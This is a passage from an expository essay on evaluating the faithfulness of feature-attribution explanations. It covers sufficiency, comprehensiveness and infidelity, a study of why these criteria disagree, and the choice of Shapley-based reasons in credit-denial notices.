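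The Shapley values rank "superb" first. It scores 2 points alone, so its sufficiency is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing it leaves 3 points, so its comprehensiveness is 5 − 3 = 2. Occlusion ranks "never" first, tied with "dull". Either word scores 0 alone, so its sufficiency is 5, and removing it lowers the score by 3, so its comprehensiveness is 3. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so the Shapley values do better on the first test and occlusion does better on the second. Selecting two words instead of one reverses both results.

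Infidelity also depends on the perturbation. Occlusion gets a perfect score when the perturbation removes single words, because it defines each word's attribution as the effect of removing that word. When the perturbation removes all three words at once, the Shapley values get a perfect score because they add up to the total change in the model's output.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict over a single selected word only when the input has at least three words. With two words, removing one leaves only the other, so the word that gives the higher output alone is also the one whose removal lowers the output more.

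Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank attributions in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four features and a score of 20, and three attributions that each select a different pair of features as the most important.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
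|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on features that work against each other. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices in defining a measure: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in these terms, including the four below.

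| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The predicted change matches the actual one | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected words removed | A large drop | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected words kept | A small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored in steps | A high score | Weighted average |

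In their view, all eight measures test whether an explanation is true of the model, but an attribution can be read in several ways. The 2 points for "superb" could mean that the score would drop by 2 without the word, that the word ranks above the others, or that 2 is its fair share of the total. Someone has to choose one of these readings before judging whether the attribution is faithful.

This seems right for the measures the framework covers. But it leaves out measures that change the model itself, such as ROAR, and requires that every explanation be scored by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal steps would disagree with all eight measures, so the framework can't show that researchers share one concept of faithfulness.

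### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can help decide between measures, and they test this on credit decisions. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons when they turn down an applicant. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how each one counted against the applicant or use a particular method to choose the reasons.

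Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values with a single baseline. Their method groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and identifies the factors that contribute most to the difference in risk score.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to picking the notice that scores highest on a faithfulness measure. The measure resets random groups of factors to the reference profile, using the weights of the Shapley kernel. It then correlates the drop in risk with the share of the notice's factors that were reset. Among notices of the same length, the highest-scoring one always lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

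The reference profile can change which reasons the notice gives. Suppose each percentage point of credit in use adds 0.04 to an applicant's risk score and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.3. The applicant uses 60% of her available credit and has six inquiries.

| Reference profile | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant: 10% used, one inquiry | **2.0** | 1.5 |
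| Barely approved applicant: 50% used, one inquiry | 0.4 | **1.5** |

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. One example method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile.

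The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log odds of default by 4, but only together. Past missed payments add 3, and inquiries add 2.5. Credit history and credit use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

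Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem.

| How the lender picks two reasons | Reasons named | Drop in risk if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects when corrected alone | Credit history, credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Missed payments and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

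The second notice lists two factors whose correction removes the same 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that this method would credit neither of two factors if either one were enough to trigger a penalty. They conclude that the purpose of the notice is sometimes a reason not to rank by Shapley values, but that it doesn't determine what to use instead. Choosing the pair with the largest joint effect, which is comprehensiveness applied to factors, looks better if applicants can act on both reasons. It is less useful to someone who needs to find a single error in her record.

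### Poor instruments or different questions?

One explanation for the conflicting rankings is that some measures are flawed. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors that found some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In the colour-counting network, replacing an irrelevant grey background pixel with a black one can change the output, so a measure that makes this replacement can wrongly count the original pixel as relevant.

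The other explanation is that the measures assess different things. The film review is the clearest evidence for this. The model has a defined score for every combination of words and both attributions are exact, so better instruments would not change any of the six results. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explainers and found that the measures did not all assess the same thing.

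Both explanations are probably true, and varying the replacement can help separate them. If a ranking changes when black replacement pixels become grey or blurred, the measure is sensitive to something most users don't care about. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency still disagree under every reasonable replacement, they are more likely to be measuring different properties of the model. This experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the replacement is also a baseline, and a lender may have good reason to prefer one baseline to another.

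A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Anyone who reports one should say what it measures, how many features were removed and what replaced them. Repeating the test with a second replacement would show whether the ranking depends on that choice. The score should also come from the model being explained, or one trained in a very similar way, since Duan and colleagues found that rankings rarely carry over from one model to another.

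Scores for random attributions are just as important. On ERASER's Movie Reviews, LIME was good at finding words that affected the classifier but barely better than random attributions at finding the words people had marked.
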